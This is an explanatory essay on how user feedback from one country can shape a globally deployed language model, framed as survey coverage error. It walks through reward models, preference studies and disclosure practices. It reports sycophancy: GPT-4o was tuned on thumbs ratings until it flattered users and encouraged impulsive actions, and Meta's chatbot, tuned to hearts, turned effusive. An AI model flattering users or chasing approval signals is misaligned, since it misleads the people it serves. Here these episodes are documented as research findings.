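# Coverage error when deployment data from one country shapes a global model

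## How can feedback from one country shape a model used everywhere?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. In pre-training, a developer trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts how the model behaves, including what it tells a user who asks about divorce or religion, when it refuses a request, and how warm or blunt it sounds. Human judgements of the model's answers guide much of post-training. Developers began by paying people to make those judgements. Some now also use deployment feedback, which consists of users' ratings, choices between answers, and conversations with a released model.

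Only people with access to a model can give feedback on it. Suppose a developer releases a model in one country, trains the next model on the reactions it collects there, and sells that model worldwide. Users in every other country would receive a model that learned what counts as a good answer from people elsewhere. In survey research, the target population is the people whose views an estimate or model should reflect, and the covered population is the part of that group that had any chance of entering the data. Coverage error arises when the rest of the target population differs from the people in the data. A telephone poll has this problem with households that have no telephone.

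Survey researchers have also developed ways to correct for coverage error. They weight the answers they have, borrow information from other sources, or interview the people they missed. Whether any of these methods could work for a language model depends first on how user feedback changes the model.

### From a thumbs-up to the next model

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process by which user feedback shapes one product, the Meta AI chatbot. Users who like an answer can press and hold it and pick a heart. The researchers took answers from the chatbot's logs and labelled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten previous turns of the conversation. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted answers in the set to 10%.

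The researchers trained a reward model on these examples. This is a smaller language model that reads a conversation and an answer and returns a single number, here the estimated probability of a heart. Its scores replaced direct user feedback in the reinforcement learning stage. At each step, the main model wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training update made the main model more likely to produce the selected answer. The researchers ran about 10,000 such steps. Two other reward models, trained on the judgements of expert annotators, scored helpfulness and safety. Their weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the run.

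The researchers then tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger. When they read the answers, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Training too heavily on hearts also produced a model that kept ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. Everyone in the test groups got the more effusive model, whether or not they had ever pressed a heart.

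Many products ask for a choice between two answers instead of a reaction to one, and most hired raters work this way too. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that the early projects turned such choices into a reward model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

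P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two. Training uses records of people's choices, called preference data, and adjusts the reward model until the formula gives those choices as high a probability as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

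The formula has no term for who made the choice. In an invented case, 70% of users in the covered country prefer A, while 60% of people in the rest of the world prefer B. A reward model trained only on the covered country puts A ahead by 0.85, and reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards A for everybody. Data from the rest of the world would have put B ahead by about 0.41. If the data pooled equal numbers of choices from both groups, 55% of the choices would favour A, and A would lead by only 0.20. The single score for each answer is a kind of average of people's preferences, and it depends on how much of the data comes from each group.

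Many later projects skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the recorded choices in one step. The feedback still comes from the same people.

The mix of preference data has visibly affected a model's behavior even within one company's dataset. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe early versions of Anthropic's assistant that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They blamed too much training for harmlessness relative to helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts. The problem concerned the assistant's manner more than its moral outlook, and the evidence that feedback shifts a model's values comes from other experiments.

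User reactions also influence which model a developer releases. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including the use of thumbs data, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Before launch, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

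So the same kind of evidence from users was used both to train the model and to help decide whether to approve it. If all of those users had lived in one country, neither the training data nor the trial could have revealed a problem that only people elsewhere would notice.

### Four kinds of survey error

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that AI developers should learn from survey methodology, the science of data collection, because few of them have training in it. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as partly a form of survey research, since it also elicits, filters and aggregates people's judgements. Survey researchers sort errors by cause because a remedy for one kind may not work on another.

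Sampling error comes from chance. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 of yesterday's choices at random, and users as a whole split evenly between two styles of answer. Each style's share of the sample will usually be within three percentage points of the true 50%, and a different 1,000 choices would give a slightly different share. With 100,000 choices, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points. For a company with millions of ratings, sampling error on any broad question is small.

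Nonresponse error comes from people who could have answered but did not. Han and colleagues found that users left a heart on roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Hearts were more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who uses the chatbot only to fix spreadsheets may never leave one, so the reward model would be trained on little evidence of what that person values.

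Measurement error occurs when a person's response records something other than the view the researcher wanted to measure. Users of Meta AI often gave a heart to end a chat warmly. In the training data, these hearts count as praise for the answer, which may help explain why the trained model began to say goodbye so affectionately. Users also rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model came to penalise even valid ones.

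Coverage error differs from other kinds of error in that the missing people had no chance to be included. A teacher in Nairobi cannot rate a model that its developer offers only in the United States. Collecting a hundred times more American ratings would not add hers, and neither would making the feedback button more inviting. Excluding Kenyans skews the feedback only if they would have rated the model differently from Americans, and nobody can check that from the American data alone.

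Whether coverage error exists depends on the target population. Ratings from American users may be adequate for a product meant for Americans but inadequate for one sold in 150 countries. A developer therefore has to decide whose views the model should reflect before it can say who is missing from the data. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of established survey standards in how developers define the population and how they aggregate and interpret judgements.

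### How the data can come from one country

Until the summer of 2026, a powerful chatbot open to only one nationality was mostly hypothetical. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both, citing national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

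The order restricted access by nationality, not location. It barred a German engineer in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not an American in Berlin. If Anthropic had blocked only the people the order covered, all feedback on its best public model would have come from US nationals. But Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned worldwide on 1 July. For most of those 18 days, neither model gathered new feedback from customers anywhere. The closest thing to a one-country release came at the end, after the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June.

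On that same day, OpenAI released a preview of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in the United States, at the government's request. Ammon News' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, adds that these partners' employees abroad could also use the models. Less than two weeks later, on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it was widening the preview to the whole world, and it launched the models publicly on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9* and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

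Neither episode is known to have affected the values of any later model. Both were short, and neither company has reported training on feedback from the restricted period. But they show two ways a government can narrow the covered population overnight, and the users who remain may not represent even one country. The people who tried GPT-5.6 in its first days were staff at hand-picked organisations, who would poorly represent the American public, let alone everyone else.

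Commercial decisions change the mix of users more slowly. In late 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, which had cost $54 a year in India, free there for a year. Google gave the 500 million customers of the telecom company Reliance Jio a $400 subscription free for 18 months, and the search company Perplexity made a similar offer to Airtel customers. A Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times as *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025), described the offers as a way to harvest multilingual training data, citing five analysts. The three companies did not answer Reuters' questions, and an OpenAI executive had presented the free plan as part of an "India-first commitment".

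The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India in December 2025, up 607% in a year and more than double the number in the United States. Google's Gemini had 17 million daily users in India and 3 million in the United States. India's share of Perplexity's daily users rose from 7% to more than a third. This growth makes the data less American and more Indian, which narrows one gap in coverage. It could also open another, because if a developer pooled all its ratings regardless of origin, a price promotion in one country would change how much that country's preferences count in the next model.

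Models with downloadable weights also separate the people who give feedback from the people who use the model. Anyone can run Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on their own machines. A firm in São Paulo that runs Qwen this way sends no thumbs-up back to Alibaba, because only users of Alibaba's own services can do that. If those users live mostly in China, and if Alibaba trains on their reactions, then Chinese users help to shape a model that people run everywhere. Both conditions are plausible, but Chalkidis's survey cites no public documentation for either. Alibaba says that annotators rank several answers to an instruction, but doesn't say how it hires them or where they live.

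### Where users live, and what developers disclose

Ordinary use of ChatGPT, the largest consumer chatbot, spans many countries rather than one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly write in a language other than English now make up over half of active users, and that the most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Since July 2023, use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Japan rose from 43rd to 35th, Brazil from 47th to 42nd, and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th.

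These figures are a limited measure of coverage. Language is only a rough guide to place, since a Spanish speaker may live in Los Angeles. Growth rates can be very high in countries that started near zero. The rankings are by messages per person, so they do not show each country's share of the total. OpenAI also leaves out countries where ChatGPT does not operate, and adults there are the clearest example of people who have no chance of being included in its deployment feedback.

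Feedback can also misrepresent the country it comes from, even when that country has many users. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) lists India among the company's largest user bases, but people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the messages there, compared with about a third worldwide. Those under 35 send about 80%. A little under 60% of Indian users have typically masculine names, whereas people with typically feminine names send slightly more than half of all messages worldwide. An "Indian preference" inferred from this feedback would mostly reflect young adults, and men more than women. Some users also withhold their data, such as a doctoral student in Hyderabad who told Reuters that he uses the free plans for three hours a day but has opted out of sharing his conversations for training.

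To get from users to training data, an outsider would need to know whose ratings a developer keeps and in what proportions. Developers once published something close to this for the people they hired. Chalkidis collected the details for the first models of this kind:

| Project | Raters | Where they lived | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | 53% in Southeast Asia, 17% in the United States | 75% under 35; about 90% with a degree |
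| Anthropic's early assistant (2022) | Crowdworkers from two online labour platforms | All in the United States | 68% White; more than 70% with a degree |

The Anthropic project is the best-documented example of preference data from a single country, though its raters were paid workers and not ordinary users. Anthropic published about 160,000 of the comparisons, and Meta included them in the training data for Llama 2's reward models, initially to get those models started while it gathered its own comparisons. Meta went on to collect about 1.4 million, so the American workers' choices were probably a modest part of the whole. Even so, their choices were used in training a second company's model, whose weights can be downloaded, although no one had decided that American crowdworkers should represent its users.

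Developers disclosed less about their raters after these early projects. Chalkidis checked the documentation of every model in the survey against the same ten questions and found nothing on rater demographics for the recent ones. Anthropic wrote that it had added some non-English feedback for Claude 2 but did not say how much. Google wrote that for certain data projects it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity, but it did not list nationality or country of residence. The most recent documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic in the survey does not make clear whether the companies still train on human preferences. Meta has acknowledged that models now generate most of its post-training data. The location of human raters may therefore matter less than it did in 2022, or their influence may only be harder to see, if the models that write and grade the new data learned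 from earlier human choices.

D'Alonzo and colleagues came to a similar view using a different method. They read OpenAI's technical reports, safety documents and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure is not enough for outsiders to judge how well a deployed system serves people with differing values.

*How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI's current account of its data sources, does not give the countries where its trainers live or the share of user data that comes from each country. It lists public internet content, material from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It also explains how users can opt out, and mentions synthetic data, including multilingual examples, as a supplement where real data are sparse or unbalanced. Readers cannot use OpenAI's usage statistics to work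 out how many of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind a given version of ChatGPT came from India and how many from the United States, because those statistics count people and messages, not the ratings that OpenAI kept for training.

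## Does one country's feedback change a model's values?

Outsiders cannot trace an opinion that ChatGPT expresses to users in one country, so researchers can test the link only on models they train themselves. A clean test would train two copies of one model, one on ratings from country A and the other on ratings from country B, with both groups judging the same answers under the same instructions. If the two copies then differed on questions about values by more than two copies trained on ratings from separate halves of country A's raters, the raters' country would be the likely cause.

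The closest experiments each differ from this design in some way. They support the claim that who gives the feedback can change how a model behaves, but none shows that ordinary ratings from one country give a model that country's values.

### Whose survey answers did early models resemble?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups within it. Because the questions were multiple choice, the researchers could measure the probability a model gave each option and compare whole distributions of opinion. The gap between the models and the American public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some of the models trained on human feedback leaned to the left.

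Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to multiple countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys, with answers from people in more than 100 countries. They tested a model from Anthropic and found that its answers over-represented the opinions of people in Western, developed countries.

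A model may answer like an American because Americans rated its answers, because Americans wrote much of the text it learned from, or because its developer wanted certain kinds of answers. Testing the model before and after post-training at least separates the effects of pre-training from the effects of everything that follows.

### Before and after post-training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, made that comparison for four chat models built on two small base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Post-training of such models usually has two steps. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from choices between answers (preference tuning), either through a reward model or by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For three of the four chat models, the researchers could also test the version produced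 by the first step.

To measure opinions, they took the 245 questions in GlobalOpinionQA that had answers from each of seven countries, and scored how closely each model's distribution of answers matched each country's. The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries, in percentage points of similarity. A negative number means the model was closer to the other country.

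| Compared with | Llama 2 before post-training | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

All the other chat models also started out closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion and finished closer to American opinion. Relative to Germany and Australia, the models' agreement with the United States did not change significantly.

The shifts amount to a few points on a 100-point scale. Human raters could have caused only the shift in Llama 2 Chat, which learned from human preferences. The other three models learned from preferences supplied by OpenAI's GPT-4. Even for Llama 2 Chat, outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the ratings and how much from the example answers, because Meta has not released the intermediate version trained only on the example answers.

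Results on English dialects suggest that the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning matter a good deal. The researchers gave models transcripts of a game in which American, Indian or Nigerian players hinted at a secret word, and asked the models to name it. The base models did about equally badly with all three groups, with roughly 5% correct for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning raised one version of Mistral by 29.3 percentage points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Preference tuning changed the scores far less. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1.

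Training meant for English speakers often improved models' performance in other languages. On a reading test in nine languages, every significant change was an improvement. The developers of Tülu 2, one of the chat models, intended to train it on example answers in English, but 13.1% of the examples were in other languages. Only 71 examples were in Bengali, and Tülu 2 got 8.2% worse in Bengali on a second test, which involves finding an answer in a passage.

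Post-training as a whole can therefore tilt a model towards American users and American opinion. Ryan and colleagues worked with finished models and could not change one part of post-training at a time, so we cannot tell from their results what the raters contributed.

### Training on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied who rated the answers. They recruited 1,095 people, almost all living in the United States (563) or Germany (525). Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Everyone's items came from the same pool of 1,761 prompts with answers, which participants in Germany read in translation.

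The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of each of seven open models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings per group. Another model scored the copies' answers, mostly on scales from 0 to 1. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

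In all three pairs, the model trained on the harsher raters' feedback scored better. Women had rated the original answers as more toxic than men did. Liberals had seen less emotional awareness in them than conservatives did, and White participants had seen less than Black participants did. The effects are small, but they are good evidence that raters' identity can affect a model's behaviour, because little else differed between the copies.

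Ali and colleagues did not train separate German and American copies, and the ratings they collected give little reason to think that such copies would have differed. After they adjusted for gender, age, politics and ethnicity, the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant on any of the five scales. It came closest to significance on helpfulness, where the odds of a higher rating were 14% lower in Germany, a difference that chance alone could produce about 7 times in 100. Every participant had read the same definition of each scale, which may have narrowed any national difference. The study also covered only two rich Western countries and one topic, and raters in the United States and Jordan could disagree much more.

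In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two existing reward models on one country's ratings at a time. The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots, often about controversial subjects, and scored the replies. The researchers used the participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. For each country, they set aside about 15% of the participants, trained on the ratings of the rest, and counted how often the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that a set-aside participant had preferred.

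Training the smaller reward model on a country's ratings raised its average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Mexico and fell by 2.3 for South Africa. The same training raised the larger, more recent reward model's average from 62.6% to 62.9%. The researchers also developed methods that filter or reweight the ratings, and the best reached 63.4% with the smaller model and 63.0% with the larger one.

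Even the bigger gain may have little to do with nationality. All the participants talked to chatbots under similar conditions in the same project, so training on Chilean ratings could help a reward model predict the choices of PRISM participants in general. Testing the reward model trained on Chilean ratings on Canadians' choices would separate the two explanations, but Oh and colleagues do not report such a test. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so topics as well as raters could differ between countries. The researchers did not use the new reward models to train a chatbot, so the effect on what users would read is unknown.

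They did test the reward models on GlobalOpinionQA, in the four countries where their method had worked best on PRISM. The similarity between the reward model's scores and the public's answers rose from about 83% to 92% for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but stayed at about 82% for Australia. The gains could mean that chat ratings contain information about national opinion, or that training made the scores less extreme. The second explanation may be right because the gains are nearly identical for three quite different countries. Testing each country's reward model against another country's answers would help here too.

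Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, came closer to changing only the country, though they used survey answers instead of ratings. They fine-tuned six open models on questions from the World Values Survey. One copy of each model learned typical German answers and another learned typical Mexican answers, with the same training settings. They tested the models on four questions that were not in the training data, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Mexican copies' average answer moved 0.038 closer to Mexico's, but the copies did not get better at matching the differences among groups of Mexicans. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a survey of 15,000 people, found wide variation within each of five countries.

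*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) likewise moved a model towards the values of chosen countries, using preference pairs that other models wrote from survey responses. So a country's data can move a model towards that country's values when the data describe those values explicitly, but most thumbs-up ratings don't.

### Why ordinary ratings may leave opinions alone

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when a model's opinions form during post-training. They saved versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points in training and asked each version 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

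Training on example answers produced the largest and fastest changes. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written examples, its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

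Bhatia and colleagues then tuned the models on two preference datasets. One contained comparisons that Anthropic had collected from American crowdworkers, which makes this a rare test of single-country preference data. The models' positions barely moved. The other dataset, UltraFeedback, contains preferences from GPT-4. The researchers also call its effect minimal, but in their own figures, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27 with one training algorithm.

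They attribute the small effects to the pairs of answers in these datasets. In most pairs, the preferred and the rejected answer take much the same position and differ in length, tone or style. The formula for preferences from Bradley and Terry shows why this matters. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of a part for its style, s, and a part for the position it takes, v. The lead of answer A over answer B is then

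r(A) − r(B) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [v(A) − v(B)]

If both answers take the same position, the second bracket is zero, and the rater's choice contains no information about which positions they prefer, whatever country they live in.

To check this explanation, the researchers had a model write pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and always labelled the same side as preferred. When they preferred the supportive side, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53. Reinforcement learning with a reward model had almost no effect, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. One country's raters can therefore change a model's opinions only if the answers they see differ in opinion and the training method allows the model to shift.

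Results from real products fit this account. Heart reactions made Meta AI's chatbot bubblier, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025. The GPT-4o episode is strong evidence that user ratings can help change a model used around the world. It doesn't show that ratings carry national values, because OpenAI did not compare users in different countries and the ratings were only one of several changes it blamed.

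People in different countries may expect different amounts of warmth, modesty or directness, and typical preference pairs record the style of an answer best. Feedback from one country may therefore change the tone of a model's answers to users in other countries, even when the model's opinions don't change.

### Where else could the values come from?

Pre-training is the most obvious alternative to user feedback as an explanation for a model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, and found that the two families differed consistently on several dimensions of human values. The researchers then trained their own reward models on different base models, using the same source and quantity of data, and again found differences that depended on the base. The same raters can produce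 reward models with different values, so a test of whether the raters' country affects those values has to hold the base model constant.

A developer can also write down the principles it wants a model to follow. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model judges answers against those principles. Ali and colleagues object that this bypasses human disagreement, because the developer fixes the principles in advance. If the principles call for balanced answers on abortion, users will mostly see balanced answers, and the developer will learn little from their ratings about their views on abortion.

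Instructions to raters can have a similar effect. If a handbook defines toxic language, raters in Munich and Chicago are supposed to apply the same definition, even if their own would differ. How a developer uses the ratings also matters. Ali and colleagues found that toxicity fell by 0.242 when they trained on every rating, but by 0.158 when they kept only the majority's verdict on each answer. This 0.084 difference is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. A researcher comparing two companies' models could easily mistake the effect of such a choice for a difference between the companies' users.

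Feedback from AI is a fourth possible source. Ryan and colleagues tested four chat models, three of which learned from GPT-4's preferences, and these three also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordan, China and Nigeria. A model can therefore shift this way even if no American rates it. GPT-4 may have learned its preferences from American raters, but it may equally have learned them from text or from OpenAI's instructions.

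Comparing models from different countries can show that they differ, but not how much of the difference comes from user feedback. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked models from several regions to describe political figures. How favourable the descriptions were depended on the maker's region and the language of the prompt. But a Chinese model and an American model also differ in the text they learn from, the laws and company rules they are trained under, and the people who rate them.

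### How much does the task matter?

A model's measured values also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on six questions, such as which country is more democratic and which has "better vibes". The model either received only the question or had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated every query 20 times, for 126,000 prompts per model.

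Across every pair of settings for each model and question, the choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was the most stable, with 15 significant differences out of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least stable, with 33. Rewording the prompt and changing the randomness of the output had much smaller effects than changing the task.

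Some shifts were common to all five models, which ranked countries of the Global South, broadly the poorer ones, higher than usual when writing a video script and lower than usual when answering the bare question. On subjective questions, the gap in average rank between these countries and the others changed by 1.9 places, out of 15, between settings. Models from French, Chinese and American companies all leaned towards the Global South on those questions, which also counts against inferring a model's preferences from its maker's nationality.

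In a second experiment, the researchers worked out how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another. Half of these exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 or more between settings.

The before-and-after figures from Ryan and colleagues come from bare multiple-choice questions. A tilt of three or four points towards American opinion might shrink, grow or change direction when the same model drafts a news article. Anyone who trains two copies of a model, each on a different country's ratings, would need to compare them on several tasks that people use models for.

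Telling the model where the user lives also changes its answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports tests of three models with English prompts that either did or did not name the user's country. Naming a country moved the answers towards collectivist values, which place the group above the individual, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, a large effect that required no new training. A model that answers like an American by default may therefore answer differently when the prompt says the user is in Jordan. One country's feedback could change only that default, or it could also weaken the model's ability to adapt to the user's country. Testing only prompts that don't name a country would not show which had happened.

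### Could later models inherit the bias?

Feedback from one country's users could also affect models they never rated. Developers now use existing models to write example answers for training new models and to judge the new models' answers, and either practice could pass on a bias.

A reward model used as a judge can even strengthen the majority preference in its training data. In the invented case from the previous section, 70% of users in the covered country preferred answer A, so the reward model scored A higher. If a developer uses that reward model to label data for the next model and always records the higher-scoring answer as the winner, A wins every time and the labels no longer reflect the 30% of users who preferred B. The developer could keep the original split by picking the winner at random, with a 70% chance of choosing A. But neither method would include the views of people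 outside the covered country, most of whom preferred B.

There is fairly direct evidence that a model trained on another model's example answers picks up its positions. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of the relevant material in WildChat as neutral, and they think this is because GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model in those conversations, tended to avoid taking sides. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and models trained on it became more supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not plan to pass on opinions. But nobody has traced GPT-3.5's caution to raters in a particular country, and it may well have begun as company policy.

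The evidence on AI judges is more mixed. Ryan and colleagues examined Starling, a reward model that learned from GPT-4's rankings of answers. They had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its overall ranking closely matched Americans' ratings of countries in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll, where 1 would be a perfect match.

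The researchers then found that the chat model trained on Starling's scores ranked countries very differently from Starling and closely matched its own base model. They think the reward model's ranking didn't affect the chat model because such questions rarely came up during preference tuning. A reward model's national bias may therefore not reach the chat model if the developer uses the reward model only on coding problems, but may reach it if the developer uses the reward model on questions about family or religion.

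The effect of feedback may also depend on whether it comes from humans or AI. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that models imitating the survey answers of people in 59 countries generally stayed more accurate after training on human preferences than after training on AI preferences.

None of these experiments trains a judge on one country's ratings and then uses that judge to train a second model. To measure how the choice of country affects the second model, researchers would have to train a separate judge on each of two countries' ratings of the same answers, use each judge to train a fresh copy of one model, and choose prompts on which people in the two countries are known to disagree.

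## How large is the error, and for whom?

The choice of target population determines both who is missing from the data and how large the coverage error is. American ratings may be far from the views of the world's adults, closer to those of people who now use AI, and closer still to an average that weights every country equally. On some questions, the ratings are too lenient for one target population and too strict for another.

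### Whose views should the ratings reflect?

Some developers do not want their raters to represent a population. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play when a developer trains a model on human feedback.

Raters may serve to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how often applicants agreed with them. If that is the aim, a lack of Kenyan raters is not an error, because the target is the preferences of a small group of people at the company.

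Raters may also supply evidence. A developer checking whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine needs raters who know about medicine, wherever they live. Whether a joke is offensive depends on what some community thinks, and the usual way to find out is to ask a representative sample of that community.

In the third role, raters have authority, like a small legislature. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The raters have this authority because they are a random or representative selection of the population and because the company has agreed to accept their decisions.

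On this account, coverage error matters for offensiveness and political controversy but hardly matters for drug doses. Coyne would leave style mostly to the company, since the model is its product. Ordinary ratings mainly reflect style, so much of the feedback from one country could be unrepresentative without wronging anyone. A company that wants customers in Jakarta still has a commercial reason to find out whether they like the model's tone.

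Where representation does matter, there are at least three candidates for the target population.

The developer could count every adult in the world equally. This fits the idea of raters as a legislature, because a model sold worldwide affects people everywhere, including some who never use it.

The target could instead count every current user equally, which makes sense if ratings are evidence of what customers want. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in early 2026. The figure was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, so this target gives poorer countries less weight than their populations would. It is also circular when access is restricted. If only Americans can use a model, their feedback has no coverage error by definition, because all current users are American.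 A developer that plans to sell the model abroad would have to use its expected users as the target.

The developer could instead give every country equal weight, so that large countries do not dominate small ones. Coyne mentions the related view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to earn it by numbers. The drawback is that one Swede would count as much as about 120 Indians. Survey organisations often report the median country, which also weights countries equally, but they do this to summarise a pattern, not because they think it is fair.

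### The coverage bias formula

Once the developer has chosen a target, the size of the bias depends on two quantities. Let W be the share of the target population that is missing from the data, C the average answer among the people covered, and M the average among the people missing. The average for the whole target population, T, is

T = (1 − W) × C + W × M

Subtracting T from C gives the bias:

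C − T = W × (C − M)

The bias is therefore the missing share multiplied by the difference between covered and missing people.

*Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020), a study from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses the formula to estimate the error from moving a large telephone health survey online. Of the 402,578 American adults interviewed by telephone, 15.0% (weighted) had not used the internet in the past month. Among internet users, 14.8% rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 38.2% of non-users. An online survey would therefore understate the share of adults in fair or poor health by 0.15 × 23.4, or 3.5 percentage points, even if every internet user took part.

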